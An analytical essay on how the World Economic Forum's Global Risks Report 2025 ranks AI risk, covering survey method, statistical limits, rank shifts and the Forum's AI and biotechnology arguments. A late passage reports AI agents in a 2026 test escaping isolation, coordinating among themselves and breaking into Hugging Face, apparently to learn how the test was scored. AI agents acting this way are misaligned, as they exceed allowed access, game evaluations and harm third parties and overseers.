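# The World Economic Forum's risk outlook for 2035: what the Global Risks Report 2025 says about AI

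## The report and the survey behind its rankings

The World Economic Forum's yearly *Global Risks Report* ranks dangers to the world by how severe several hundred leaders and experts expect them to be. The Forum is the Swiss-based organisation that runs the Davos meeting of political and business leaders. The first edition of the report appeared in 2006. Mark Elsner, Grace Atkinson and Saadia Zahidi wrote the 20th, *Global Risks Report 2025*, which came out on 15 January 2025. The Forum defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. Of the 33 risks on its 2025 list, harm from AI ranked sixth for the next ten years and 31st for the next two.

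The report has two chapters. Chapter 1, "Global Risks 2025: A world of growing divisions", covers the current year and the period to 2027. Chapter 2, "Global Risks 2035: The point of no return", looks ten years ahead in six parts: the long-term survey results, a short section on background trends, in-depth sections on pollution, biotechnology and "super-ageing" societies, and a look back over 20 years of reports. None of the six is about AI. The main text on misinformation, algorithmic bias and surveillance is in Chapter 1 (Section 1.5), so the 2035 chapter gives AI a high rank without much explanation.

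The World Economic Forum calls the background trends structural forces, meaning long-term shifts that can change the speed, spread and scope of risks without being risks themselves. The four forces are climate change, geostrategic shifts, demographic bifurcation (changes in the size and structure of populations) and technological acceleration. Technological acceleration refers to developments made possible by exponential growth in computing power, and the Forum warns that it could quickly produce new and unpredictable risks. Much of AI fits that description, so AI appears in the report both as a risk that respondents score and as part of a structural force, which they do not score.

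### From question to rank

The rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), which the World Economic Forum runs among people in its networks in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society. The survey for the 2025 edition ran from 2 September to 18 October 2024. The Forum received 1,112 responses and kept 909. It discarded responses that gave only personal details, responses that took less than two minutes, and repeat submissions, which it checked for using browser cookies and IP addresses.

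The ranks come from one survey question, which asked respondents to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each of the 33 risks on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Respondents were asked to consider the effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. For each period, the Forum took a simple average of the answers for each risk, called the severity score, and sorted the risks by that score. A risk's two-year rank is its place in the 2027 list, and its ten-year rank is its place in the 2035 list. The Forum does not describe weighting the answers or having experts adjust the order afterwards.

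All 909 respondents answered the opening question, which asked for the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2025, but only 780 rated the severity of risks. That figure includes anyone who scored at least one risk for at least one period, so the average for a particular risk may be based on fewer people's scores. Another question showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked what each would trigger. The Forum bases its map of connections between risks on the answers of the 596 people who responded.

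Of the 909 respondents, 39.7% live in Europe, 16.1% in Northern America, 12.1% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 9% in Southern Asia, 6% in the Middle East and Northern Africa, and 5.6% in Sub-Saharan Africa. Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, accounts for 4.4%, or about 40 people. Because the average is unweighted, Europe's respondents together count about seven times as much as Sub-Saharan Africa's. Business accounts for 36% of respondents, academia for 19%, government for 17%, civil society for 13% and international organisations for 12%, and 61.1% of respondents are men. The Forum also asked people for their area of expertise, but its printed profile of the sample leaves that out, so readers cannot tell how many of those who rated AI know much about it.

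Six of the 33 risks fall under the heading "technological". The Forum's definitions, somewhat shortened, are these:

| Survey item | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Intended or unintended harm from advances in AI, including generative AI, to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | The same kinds of harm from biotechnology, quantum computing, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces |
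| Misinformation and disinformation | Persistent, widely spread false information, deliberate or not, that shifts opinion towards distrust of facts and authority |
| Cyber espionage and warfare | Use of cyber tools by states or others to control, disrupt or damage networks, or to steal sensitive data |
| Censorship and surveillance | Observation of people, or suppression of information, on a scale that significantly infringes human and civil rights |
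| Online harms | Digital behaviour that damages mental health, such as child sexual abuse online, harassment and bullying |

### One item for all of AI

The AI item covers harms ranging from a hiring program that turns down qualified women to a system that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, and each respondent gives a single number for all of them.

Much AI-related harm also falls under other risks on the list. Fabricated videos fit under misinformation. The Forum's definition of unemployment risk mentions displacement due to automation, and the Forum classes the concentration of key technologies in a few hands as an economic risk. Two respondents with the same opinions about AI could therefore score the AI item differently because one had already counted job losses under unemployment.

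A similar issue came up in a Davos session on the report, transcribed in Digital Watch's *World in Numbers* (2025). Bronwen Maddox, director of the think tank Chatham House, was worried that economic risks ranked so low. Samir Saran, president of the Observer Research Foundation, who has worked on several editions of the report, replied that many economic worries fall under inequality and lack of opportunity, which the Forum classes as societal risks. If so, the low economic ranks partly reflect how the Forum categorizes risks, and AI's rank may too.

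*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, divides AI risk more finely than the GRPS, into 24 subdomains, six of which concern the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Its researchers also had to define words like "catastrophic" in monetary terms. In pilot tests they found a floor of $10 billion in losses too low, because estimates of present damage already exceed it. The GRPS scale has no such thresholds. It labels only its two ends, "low severity" and "high severity", so two respondents who expect the same harm may score it differently, one giving it a 5 and the other a 7.

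### Severity, probability and gaps

The 2025 severity scores come from a single question about "likely impact", and they are not probabilities. The Forum used to ask about likelihood and impact separately. According to Zurich's *Global Risks Landscape 2017*, respondents in 2016 rated the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 7 and its impact from 1 to 5. People can read "likely impact" in two ways. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be terrible but improbable might answer 7, for how bad it would be, or 3, for how much harm to expect once its low probability is taken into account. The Forum itself uses "severity" inconsistently. Its survey appendix explains severity as impact, but its definition of an "under-the-radar risk" explains it as "likelihood or impact".

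All 33 risks scored higher over ten years than over two, which the World Economic Forum takes as a sign of a markedly deteriorating landscape. But the ten-year period includes the two-year one, so a respondent who added up the harm expected in each period would score the longer one at least as high, even if the world were getting no more dangerous. The order of risks within each list is therefore better evidence than the general rise in scores between the lists.

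The rankings also don't show how far apart the risks scored. The risk ranked sixth could lead the seventh by half a point or by a hundredth of a point. The Forum's ten-year ratings for pollution, which ranked tenth, give a sense of the scale. The maximum score of 7 was given by 23% of raters, while 24% gave a 6, 20% a 5, 15% a 4, 12% a 3, 5% a 2 and 2% a 1. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) These shares give a mean score of about 5.1 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores scatter around the mean, of about 1.6.

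If the raters were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margin of error on that mean would be 1.96 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of raters. This gives ±0.11 for 780 raters and ±0.46 for 46. The Middle East and Northern Africa, with its 6% share, would contribute about 46 of the 780, and the Forum identifies it as the only region with a geopolitical risk in its ten-year top five.

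An error of 0.11 matters for the rankings because 33 risks share the scale. If their averages were spread evenly over two full points, neighbouring risks would be about 0.06 apart. Comparisons are helped by having the same people rate all the risks, because a respondent who scores everything high raises both averages in a pair. But even with a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of ratings and the same scatter in each, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is again about 0.11, still larger than the gap. A move of one or two places from one year to the next could therefore easily be noise, but the 25-place difference between AI's two-year and ten-year ranks is much less likely to be.

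All of this assumes random sampling, and the GRPS is nothing of the kind. The Forum approaches people it already has ties with, and they choose whether to take part. Some 14% of the respondents it kept then gave no severity ratings at all, though the published profile of the sample includes them. If people who worry about global risks are keener to fill in a long questionnaire about them, the averages will be too high however many take part: a larger sample shrinks random error and does nothing about this kind. Nor does the Forum publish the number of people it invited, so nobody can work out a response rate. (The 2026 AI study could track 826 of its invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey, or 20%.)

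Ranks can also move because the sample changes. The average age of respondents fell from 55 to 43 between the 2012 and 2013 editions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2013 by numbers* (2013). In a chart note in *Global Risks 2013* (2013), the Forum warned that some of the movements came from the make-up of the sample. The number of respondents also fell by more than a third, from 1,490 in the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) to 909 in the 2025 edition.

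Averaging also assumes that the step from 6 to 7 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. The scores are ordinal, meaning they put answers in order without fixing the distances between them. If half the respondents score one risk 7 and the other half score it 2, it averages 4.5 and ranks below a risk that everyone scores 5. But if a 7 is so much worse than a 6 that it should count as 10, the first risk averages 6 and ranks higher. This matters most for risks that divide opinion, and AI may well be one.

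### Critics and the Forum's defence

Some of the sharpest published criticism is about whether perceptions of risk match reality. In *Misperceptions of Risk*, Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach (2024), writing from within Zurich Insurance, a longtime partner in producing the report, argue that respondents judge risks by what has just happened to them. For example, infectious disease ranked sixth in the survey soon after the outbreak of COVID-19, but two years later it had dropped to 23rd on the two-year list and 19th on the ten-year list. The data they cite on epidemic risk stayed roughly flat.

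*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihoods in the 2006 to 2024 editions with the shocks that followed. In most categories of risk, the two did not match. It also criticises the reports as business-centred, which is at least consistent with a survey sample whose largest group comes from business.

Rikard Lundgren, who heads the advisory firm SteenDier, objects to the fixed list. In *WEF Annual risk report, 2025*, Lundgren argues that scoring well-known risks gives a false impression of precision and misses new and fast-changing risks, which may be the most dangerous. The argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, where the worrying risks may be ones nobody has thought to list. However, respondents could add their own risks, and Lundgren is wrong to fault the Forum for ignoring debt, which is on the list.

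The main defence of the survey is that it is meant to gather perceptions of risk, not to measure risk itself. Erwann Michel-Kerjan, then a member of the report's advisory board, argued this in Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* (2017), writing that it would be unreasonable to expect precise measurement of so many risks. Michel-Kerjan also claimed some successes, including the 2007 edition, which listed a collapse in asset prices among its top risks a year before the financial crisis. But the report tracks 30 to 40 risks every year, so a few successes are to be expected, and the comparison across all editions is the better test.

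Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015) provide some independent support for the respondents' judgement in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*. They used the likelihood ratings and the links between risks from the 2013 survey to model how 50 risks set one another off. They fitted the model to a monthly record of which risks had materialised between 2000 and 2012, and it matched the record better when it included the links that the experts had drawn. The answers therefore held information, but because the record ends before the 2013 edition came out, the model shows only that the experts had a fair picture of the recent past. The researchers also note that the 2013 edition printed 95% margins of error, at 1 to 2% of the average scores, whereas the 2025 survey appendix has none.

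The Forum supplements the GRPS with its Executive Opinion Survey (EOS). Between April and August 2024, it gave over 11,000 business leaders in 121 economies a list of 34 risks and asked which five were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years. The Forum ranks the risks in each country by how many executives picked them. This shows local concerns that a global average hides, such as water shortages, which executives in India put first. The Forum also drew on 96 outside experts, through interviews, workshops and meetings, and on 59 of its own staff. Their contributions went into the text of the report, while the global ranks are simple averages of the GRPS scores. Because the EOS covers only the next two years, it can't be used to check where GRPS respondents placed AI for 2035.

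## How AI and other technology risks ranked, 2024 to 2026

In the 2025 edition, adverse outcomes of AI technologies ranked 31st of 33 risks for the two years to 2027 (Chapter 1) and sixth for the ten years to 2035 (Chapter 2). The table compares these ranks with those of the other technological risks and with those in the 2024 and 2026 editions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) surveyed 1,490 people on 34 risks in September and October 2023. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 people on 33 risks in August and September 2025.

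| Survey item | 2024: two-year rank | 2024: ten-year rank | 2025: two-year rank | 2025: ten-year rank | 2026: two-year rank | 2026: ten-year rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 6 | 31 | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber espionage and warfare ("cyber insecurity" in 2024 and 2026) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
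| Censorship and surveillance | 21 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 34 | 24 | 33 | 23 | 33 | 25 |
| Online harms | not on the list | not on the list | outside the top ten | outside the top ten | 12 | 18 |

In the 2025 edition, misinformation ranks first over two years and fifth over ten, and cyber espionage ranks fifth over two years and ninth over ten. Both scored higher over ten years than over two, but other risks gained more, so the lower ranks don't mean that respondents expect either problem to shrink.

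Fewer technological risks ranked in the top ten in 2022 than in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists one in each of the 2022 top tens. Cyber insecurity was seventh in the two-year ranking, and a broad item called "adverse tech advances" was eighth in the ten-year ranking. In 2026, the two-year top ten included two technological risks and the ten-year top ten included three.

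### Why AI climbs 25 places

AI rises 25 places between the two lists in the 2025 edition, while biodiversity loss rises 19, from 21st to second. However, biodiversity loss has the larger increase in severity score, according to the World Economic Forum in Chapter 2.

A change in rank measures how many other risks an item has passed, regardless of the gaps between their scores. Biodiversity loss started at 21st and climbed 19 places, out of a possible 20. AI started at 31st, so it could climb up to 30. If scores near the bottom of the list are bunched together, a small gain there is enough to pass several risks, while the same gain near the top might not be enough to pass one.

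The 2024 edition shows the same pattern. The World Economic Forum reports that biodiversity loss gained two points on the seven-point scale and rose 17 places, while AI gained fewer points but rose 23 places.

The Forum doesn't give AI's average ratings in its text, but its figures for pollution set a lower limit on how much AI's average rose between the two-year and ten-year lists. Pollution's ratings average about 4.2 over two years and 5.1 over ten. AI ranked below pollution on the two-year list and above it on the ten-year list, so its average must have risen by more than pollution's, or more than about 0.8 points. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain an increase that large.

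### Who ranked AI high

Chapter 2 of the report breaks down the ten-year ranking by region and by type of organisation. AI is in the top five in two of the eight regions shown, the Middle East and Northern Africa (52 respondents) and South-Eastern Asia (46 respondents). Some respondents gave no severity ratings, so the two lists probably reflect the views of about 45 and 40 people, too few to estimate an average rating more precisely than about half a point either way. The order within a regional top five is therefore not very meaningful, and AI's absence from the top five elsewhere may not be either.

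The two regions make up about 11% of the sample. If people there scored AI a full point higher than everyone else did, they would raise its global average by about 0.11 points. That might be enough to move AI from eighth place to sixth, but it would rank high even without those regions.

AI is also in the ten-year top ten for business, government, civil society and international organisations, but not for academia, whose top ten includes state-based armed conflict, involuntary migration and pollution. The academic group covers every discipline, and the Forum doesn't say how many of its respondents work on AI, so the ranking doesn't show that the people who know AI best worry about it least. AI could also have come 11th in that group, just behind the tenth risk.

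In the Executive Opinion Survey, which covers risks over the next two years, AI ranked high in a few countries. Business leaders in Azerbaijan named it more often than any other risk, and in Canada it tied for fifth. Because the survey counts mentions and doesn't measure severity, these results can't be compared directly with rankings in the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS).

### How changes to the list move the ranks

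AI fell from 29th to 31st on the two-year list between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The World Economic Forum describes this as a slight decline in Chapter 1 of the 2025 edition. Most of the decline comes from how the Forum rearranged the list.

In the 2024 edition, five risks ranked below AI in the two-year outlook: unemployment; biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards; terrorist attacks; natural disasters unrelated to weather; and frontier technologies. For the next survey, the Forum merged unemployment into "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", which ranked 13th, and terrorism into state-based armed conflict, which ranked third. Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards rose eight places to 23rd, the only risk listed separately in both years to overtake AI. AI ranked 31st of 33, above only natural disasters unrelated to weather and frontier technologies.

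The other changes for the 2025 edition bear more directly on the technological risks:

- The Forum added online harms.
- It renamed cyber insecurity "cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime into an economic item, "crime and illicit economic activity (incl. cyber)".
- It moved technological power concentration, which had ranked 12th on both lists in 2024, into another economic item, "concentration of strategic resources and technologies".

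Changing a few words in a risk's name may move it more than ten places in the ranking. Crime and illicit economic activity ranked 28th over two years and 31st over ten in the 2024 edition. It rose to 11th and 15th in the 2025 edition, when the World Economic Forum added cybercrime to the item. For the 2026 edition the Forum went back to the name "cyber insecurity", and crime fell to 23rd and 29th. The wording changes are the likelier cause of both shifts, though respondents may really have been much more worried about crime for that one year.

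Concentration of strategic resources is a similar case. In Chapter 1 the Forum counts it among the sharp rises in economic concern, up 12 places to 12th. But technological power concentration, one of the two risks combined in this item, already ranked 12th the year before, so the new item may only have inherited that rank. The Forum also reports that lack of economic opportunity or unemployment rose 17 places to 13th, counting from unemployment's previous rank of 30th. Lack of economic opportunity had been part of a risk that ranked sixth, and counted from there the new item fell seven places.

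The World Economic Forum added censorship and surveillance to the list in the 2024 edition as one of seven new risks, so the three editions in the table are its whole record. Its rank has risen consistently, from 21st to 14th over two years, and its definition has stayed broadly the same.

The opening question about the current year also changed, though this doesn't affect the severity ranks. For the 2024 edition, respondents could choose up to five possible crises from a separate list of 20. Of these respondents, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation, but the list had no option for harm from AI in general. For the 2025 edition, respondents had to choose one of the same 33 risks that they rated for severity. The percentages from the two years therefore can't be compared, and the 2024 question didn't measure how many people expected other kinds of AI crisis that year.

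AI's ten-year rank is more reliable. The same five risks ranked above it in 2024 and 2025: extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, natural resource shortages and misinformation. The Forum didn't redefine any of the five between those editions, and no new or combined risk overtook AI.

AI rose from sixth to fifth in the 2026 edition because natural resource shortages fell from fourth to sixth, which also moved misinformation up a place. The other risks in the top six kept their order, so AI's average score could have stayed the same or even fallen a little. The World Economic Forum reports that AI was again among the risks whose scores rose most between the two-year and ten-year periods, and that biodiversity loss again rose the most.

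### Do stable ranks mean that little was done?

Five of the top ten risks, including AI, kept the same ten-year rank from 2024 to 2025. The World Economic Forum writes in Chapter 2 that the stable outlook suggests little has been achieved in reducing or solving the risks, but this conclusion doesn't follow from the ranks.

A rank can only show whether a risk got better or worse compared with the others. If governments and companies made every risk much less dangerous, and respondents scored each one a full point lower, every rank would stay the same. The same would happen if every risk got a full point worse.

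Even a stable score would be ambiguous. AI developers could make real progress on safety while their systems became more capable, and respondents might judge that the two cancelled out. Anyone trying to reduce a ten-year risk also has little time between surveys, and the end of the period moves from 2034 to 2035.

The question about the general outlook is a better measure for the Forum's purpose. Respondents choose from five descriptions ranging from "calm" to "stormy". The share who expected one of the two worst, "turbulent" or "stormy", over ten years was 63% in the 2024 edition and 62% in the 2025 edition. This supports the view that pessimism hardly changed between those editions, although the question measures mood and covers all risks together. The share fell to 57% in the 2026 edition.

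In the 2026 edition, most environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking and all of them fell in severity score. The World Economic Forum rightly treats the lower scores as separate evidence that concern had declined in absolute terms. It concludes that people were giving the environment less priority and doesn't suggest that anyone had made it safer, which may well be correct. But if stable ranks mean that nothing was done, and falling ranks and scores mean that people stopped paying attention, it's hard to see what result would count as success. AI's unchanged sixth place is no evidence either way on whether efforts to make it safer worked.

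### The low two-year rank and the events of 2026

In Chapter 1 of the 2025 edition, the Forum seemed uneasy that AI ranked near the bottom of the two-year list, and warned against complacency. A year later, when AI ranked 30th, it suggested that respondents may see harm from AI as still distant, or as part of other, more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), another Forum report, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the most significant driver of change in cybersecurity in the coming year. The share whose organisations check the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. Scoop's *New Report*, a press text on the same survey, adds that 87% had seen AI-related vulnerabilities increase during 2025. AI-driven change can also help defenders, and the survey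 was specifically about cybersecurity. Still, people with these views could reasonably score cyber insecurity high and AI low to avoid counting the same harm twice.

Answers to the current-year question suggest that AI divides respondents. In the 2025 edition, AI ranked 13th among the risks considered most likely to cause a global crisis that year. In the 2026 edition it ranked eighth, with 4% of the votes, or roughly 50 people, but 30th by average severity over two years. Respondents could choose only one risk for the current year, so a risk could rank high if a small group feared it above everything else. Average severity favors risks that nearly everyone considers fairly serious. Both results would follow if a minority expected an AI crisis very soon and a majority expected little harm before 2028.

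These ranks can be compared with events in 2026. In July, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

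The UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted a marked rise since September in attacks on computer systems by people using AI agents, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not new in kind.

These events fell within the two-year period of both the 2025 and the 2026 editions, and in the July attack, agents did something nobody had told them to do. A respondent who gave AI a 1 or a 2 because they didn't expect such harm until the 2030s was wrong about the timing.

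They don't show that 31st was the wrong place. Showing that would require comparing the worldwide harm from AI with the harm from the risks just above it, such as inflation, which was 29th. A break-in at one company falls far short of the worldwide damage that the Forum's definition of a global risk requires. It matters more for what it suggests about the chance of something worse, which the severity question doesn't measure separately. The period to 2027 also isn't over yet. The World Economic Forum states in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report doesn't offer predictions, but a list of expected impacts over two years is close enough to a prediction that readers can fairly check it against events.

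The autumn attacks are also hard to assign to a single item. Those carried out by spies or soldiers belong under cyber espionage and warfare, which respondents ranked fifth, while those carried out by criminals belong under crime, which ranked 11th. One could argue that respondents to the 2025 survey anticipated these attacks quite well, under other names. The Hugging Face break-in fits the AI item better, since it was an unintended result of advances in AI and no human attacker directed it.

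The next edition will also be hard to interpret, because of the timing of its survey. If the Forum ran it at the usual time of year, respondents answered soon after the July break-in, some while the autumn attacks were in the news. AI's two-year rank may rise in January 2027, as infectious disease's did after the COVID-19 outbreak. It would take several more editions to tell whether respondents had changed their minds about AI or were reacting to the news.

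## The long-term story about AI: from "AI in charge" to biotechnology

AI entered the World Economic Forum's top ten risks for the next ten years in the 2024 edition, and that year's long-term chapter included a section on it, "AI in charge". AI stayed in sixth place in the 2025 edition, but the long-term chapter has no such section and discusses AI mainly as something that speeds up biotechnology. The Forum returned to AI as a separate theme in 2026.

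### "AI in charge": the 2024 argument

The World Economic Forum lists several worries that respondents to the 2024 survey had about AI: misinformation, job losses, crime and cyberattacks, bias, the use of AI in critical decisions, AI weapons, and artificial general intelligence, which the Forum describes as AI that learns to accomplish any human or animal task. 27% of raters gave AI the maximum severity score of 7 for the ten-year period, compared with 5% for the two-year period.

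The Forum's own argument starts with the few companies and countries that control most stages of the generative AI supply chain. By the Forum's figures, Nvidia had 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in machine learning, the Dutch company ASML reportedly had 90% of the market for the machines that print circuits onto chips, and Taiwan's TSMC had about 56% of contract chip manufacturing. Newcomers can't easily enter the market because they need a lot of money up front, scarce specialists, and data that the established companies already own.

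Governments could in principle restrain these companies, but the World Economic Forum expects several governments to put national security first. In its survey of executives in 113 economies, national security ranked as the top current driver of innovation and industrial policy in 28. A government that sees AI as an asset against rival states has a reason not to slow its own developers. The Forum therefore warns that commercial motives and "tech wars" between states may outpace efforts to regulate.

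Regulation might even help the largest companies. A licensing system would give governments more oversight of the most advanced AI, but the Forum thinks it could also entrench the companies that already lead. Governments that depend on those companies' technology may give them an outsized say in writing the rules. The Forum notes that responsible-AI teams were among the first cut when technology companies reduced staff, which it takes as an early sign that the industry won't police itself.

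The World Economic Forum says that companies and countries that produce AI can use it to make the next breakthrough, so their lead grows. Poorer countries may miss out on gains in productivity, health and education while being less able to withstand AI-assisted crime and misinformation. They also have few AI specialists, which makes it harder for their governments to regulate AI well. Developers could make countries with little bargaining power accept responsibility for biased algorithms or wrong diagnoses in return for access to the technology. But some countries do have leverage, such as Chile and Indonesia, which supply critical minerals, and Norway and Singapore, which have capital to invest.

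The last step of the argument is that an AI system could start a war by mistaking a routine show of force, such as fighter jets flying close to a rival's airspace, for a real threat. The Forum considers nuclear weapons the most severe case. AI could help a country defend itself by shortening the time it needs to decide. But AI might also help an enemy find and destroy the weapons a country keeps for retaliation, and rivals would have almost no way to detect that someone was building such a system. A country that fears losing its weapons has more reason to use them early. The Forum says the consequences could be existential.

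Nuclear escalation is the only path to an existential catastrophe that the Forum describes in any detail. The Forum discusses self-improving models in only one sentence, where it warns about people giving them growing control over the physical world. It mentions artificial general intelligence only in the list of respondents' concerns. The Forum suggests that AI's high ten-year rank reflects the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks, but it doesn't explain how an AI system might itself come to be in charge. In introducing the theme, it asks whether technology could put "tech – and its concentrated owners – in charge", and most of its argument is about the owners.

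The World Economic Forum's proposed remedies include teaching AI literacy in public education and in training for journalists and decision-makers. For national regulators, it lists registration and licensing of the most powerful models, tiered access to computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, identity checks on customers, mandatory incident reporting, and audits. Internationally, it mentions calls for a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, and suggests a registry of crucial AI systems. It adds that the most existential risks will require joint restraint by the major powers.

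The Forum's own argument raises problems for two of these remedies. The Forum lists licensing despite having just warned that it could entrench the leading companies, and doesn't say how to avoid that. Mutual restraint requires rival powers to cooperate on a technology that, on the Forum's account, they treat as a matter of national security.

### "Losing control of biotech?"

Section 2.4 of the 2024 edition was titled "AI in charge". In the 2025 edition, Section 2.4 is "Losing control of biotech?", which is based on the survey item "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", ranked 23rd among risks over the next ten years. The World Economic Forum had already linked AI to biological weapons in 2024, in a short box within "AI in charge". In the 2025 key findings, the Forum describes biotechnology risks as "supercharged by AI".

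The World Economic Forum expects AI-driven biotechnology to make biological weapons easier and cheaper to develop over the next decade, and it sees a risk that terrorists as well as states could build them. A laboratory costs relatively little to set up, so the main barrier is scientific expertise, a barrier the Forum thinks will be "far from insurmountable". Governments can detect nuclear programmes fairly easily by monitoring materials and equipment, but they have no equivalent way to detect biological ones. However, the Forum classes these risks as low-probability and high-impact, and it notes that turning a toxic substance into a usable weapon takes considerable expertise of a different kind.

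It's hard to tell how much of the danger comes from AI. The Forum writes that AI helps both legitimate researchers and attackers make sense of large datasets, and its one example of AI at work is a drug-discovery study. It doesn't discuss chatbots in this section, although it warned in the 2024 box that they could help people with no technical training.

The report also discusses AI in connection with brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a person's neural signals to a computer. Some people with quadriplegia already have them as implants. The Forum expects healthy people to want them too within ten years, perhaps with an AI "add on" that extends their knowledge or productivity. The connected device might be able to read its user's thoughts, which could give the company or state that manages it a form of control over the user. The user might be able to escape only by having the implant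 removed. This threat to privacy comes from the connection and from whoever runs it, so it would exist without the AI add-on, which matters here mainly because it would give more people a reason to get an implant.

The World Economic Forum wants intergovernmental agreements on acceptable uses of biotechnology and a global ethical oversight body of widely respected people and leading scientists. It admits that the political will for this is unlikely to exist for some time. Until then, it suggests agreeing on broad norms, and it cites the World Health Organization's 2021 framework on human genome editing as progress. It also recommends teaching the public about biotechnology, including people who experiment outside recognised institutions, and making public-sector work more attractive to leading scientists so that regulators can keep up.

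None of these measures applies to the companies that develop AI models. If AI will bring biological weapons within reach of more people, one would expect at least some of the 2024 proposals, such as audits or incident reporting, to appear again. The WHO framework is also an odd fit, since it covers human gene editing, not weapons.

### The drug-discovery study

The Forum's main example of AI misuse is a 2022 study by Urbina and co-authors, who used software a company had developed to search for new medicines. The Forum calls the study "a laboratory experiment" and writes that within six hours the AI system had generated 40,000 compounds at least as toxic as a known nerve agent.

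The work took place entirely on a computer. The molecules were predictions, and nobody made any of them, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from King's College London, the university of one of the co-authors. The item describes the 40,000 molecules as highly toxic and adds that some appeared even more toxic than a known nerve agent, which is a weaker claim than the Forum's.

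The study also concerned chemical agents, although the Forum cites it under the heading "Broadening bioweapons threat". Unlike a virus, a chemical agent can't multiply and spread from person to person. Soon after describing the study, the Forum warns that someone may release a virus that causes the next pandemic, but the study isn't evidence for that. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese-language article whose title means roughly "The day AI gives rise to biological weapons", also mixes up chemical and biological weapons when it uses the same 40,000 molecules.

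The study does show that people can build a useful tool without thinking about how others might misuse it. According to King's College London, the company first considered the question when it was invited to speak about misuse at an arms-control conference in Switzerland. The researchers recommended better ethical training for science students, controlled online access to models, and a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities. The Forum could have drawn on these ideas, which deal with AI more directly than its own remedies.

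### Evidence on biological misuse from 2025 and 2026

There is better evidence on whether AI lowers the barrier of expertise. In 2025, Active Site studied whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help novices with biological laboratory work, and found that the models of the time didn't. One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't easily pick up from text.

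*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. It also found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

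This makes the Forum's forecast more plausible, because developers can reduce wrong advice by improving their models, and they are already doing so. Better models might change little if the only problem were a lack of practical skill. However, more accurate advice doesn't prove that a novice could now do the work. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with newer models to find out.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, also warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish. Carrying out a project takes more than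 answering questions, so good scores on the questions alone would exaggerate the danger.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked these chats voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use. Because the users were scientists, the report can't settle whether AI helps amateurs. It is more relevant to people who already have the expertise and might use AI to get further or work faster, a possibility the Forum gives less attention to.

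Experts disagree about how worried to be. Gounder is "very, very worried", while MIT Technology Review notes that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient. The Forum seems to have been right about the direction of change. But when it published its report in January 2025, the available models were probably not much help to an untrained person in a laboratory.

### Technology in the 20-year review

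The 2025 report's ten-year chapter ends with a look back at 20 years of reports. There, the World Economic Forum calls technological acceleration "the structural force to watch" because perceptions of long-term technological risks have been among the most volatile in the survey's history. The Forum acknowledges that this may be because the current technology items are relatively new, but it still takes the volatility as a warning that technology may be the most likely source of unexpected risks.

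This is a weak argument. The Forum has often changed the items in this category, which is enough to make the ranks fluctuate. Even if respondents did keep changing their minds, that would show they were unsure, not that technology is more likely to surprise them.

In 2006 the Forum's list of technological risks included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, "pervasive computing" and the convergence of technologies. None of these corresponds to AI, misinformation or cyber espionage, the three technological risks in the top ten of the 2025 report's ten-year outlook. The technologies that would cause the most concern two decades later would have been hard to guess in 2006, and the Forum expects the category to change significantly again.

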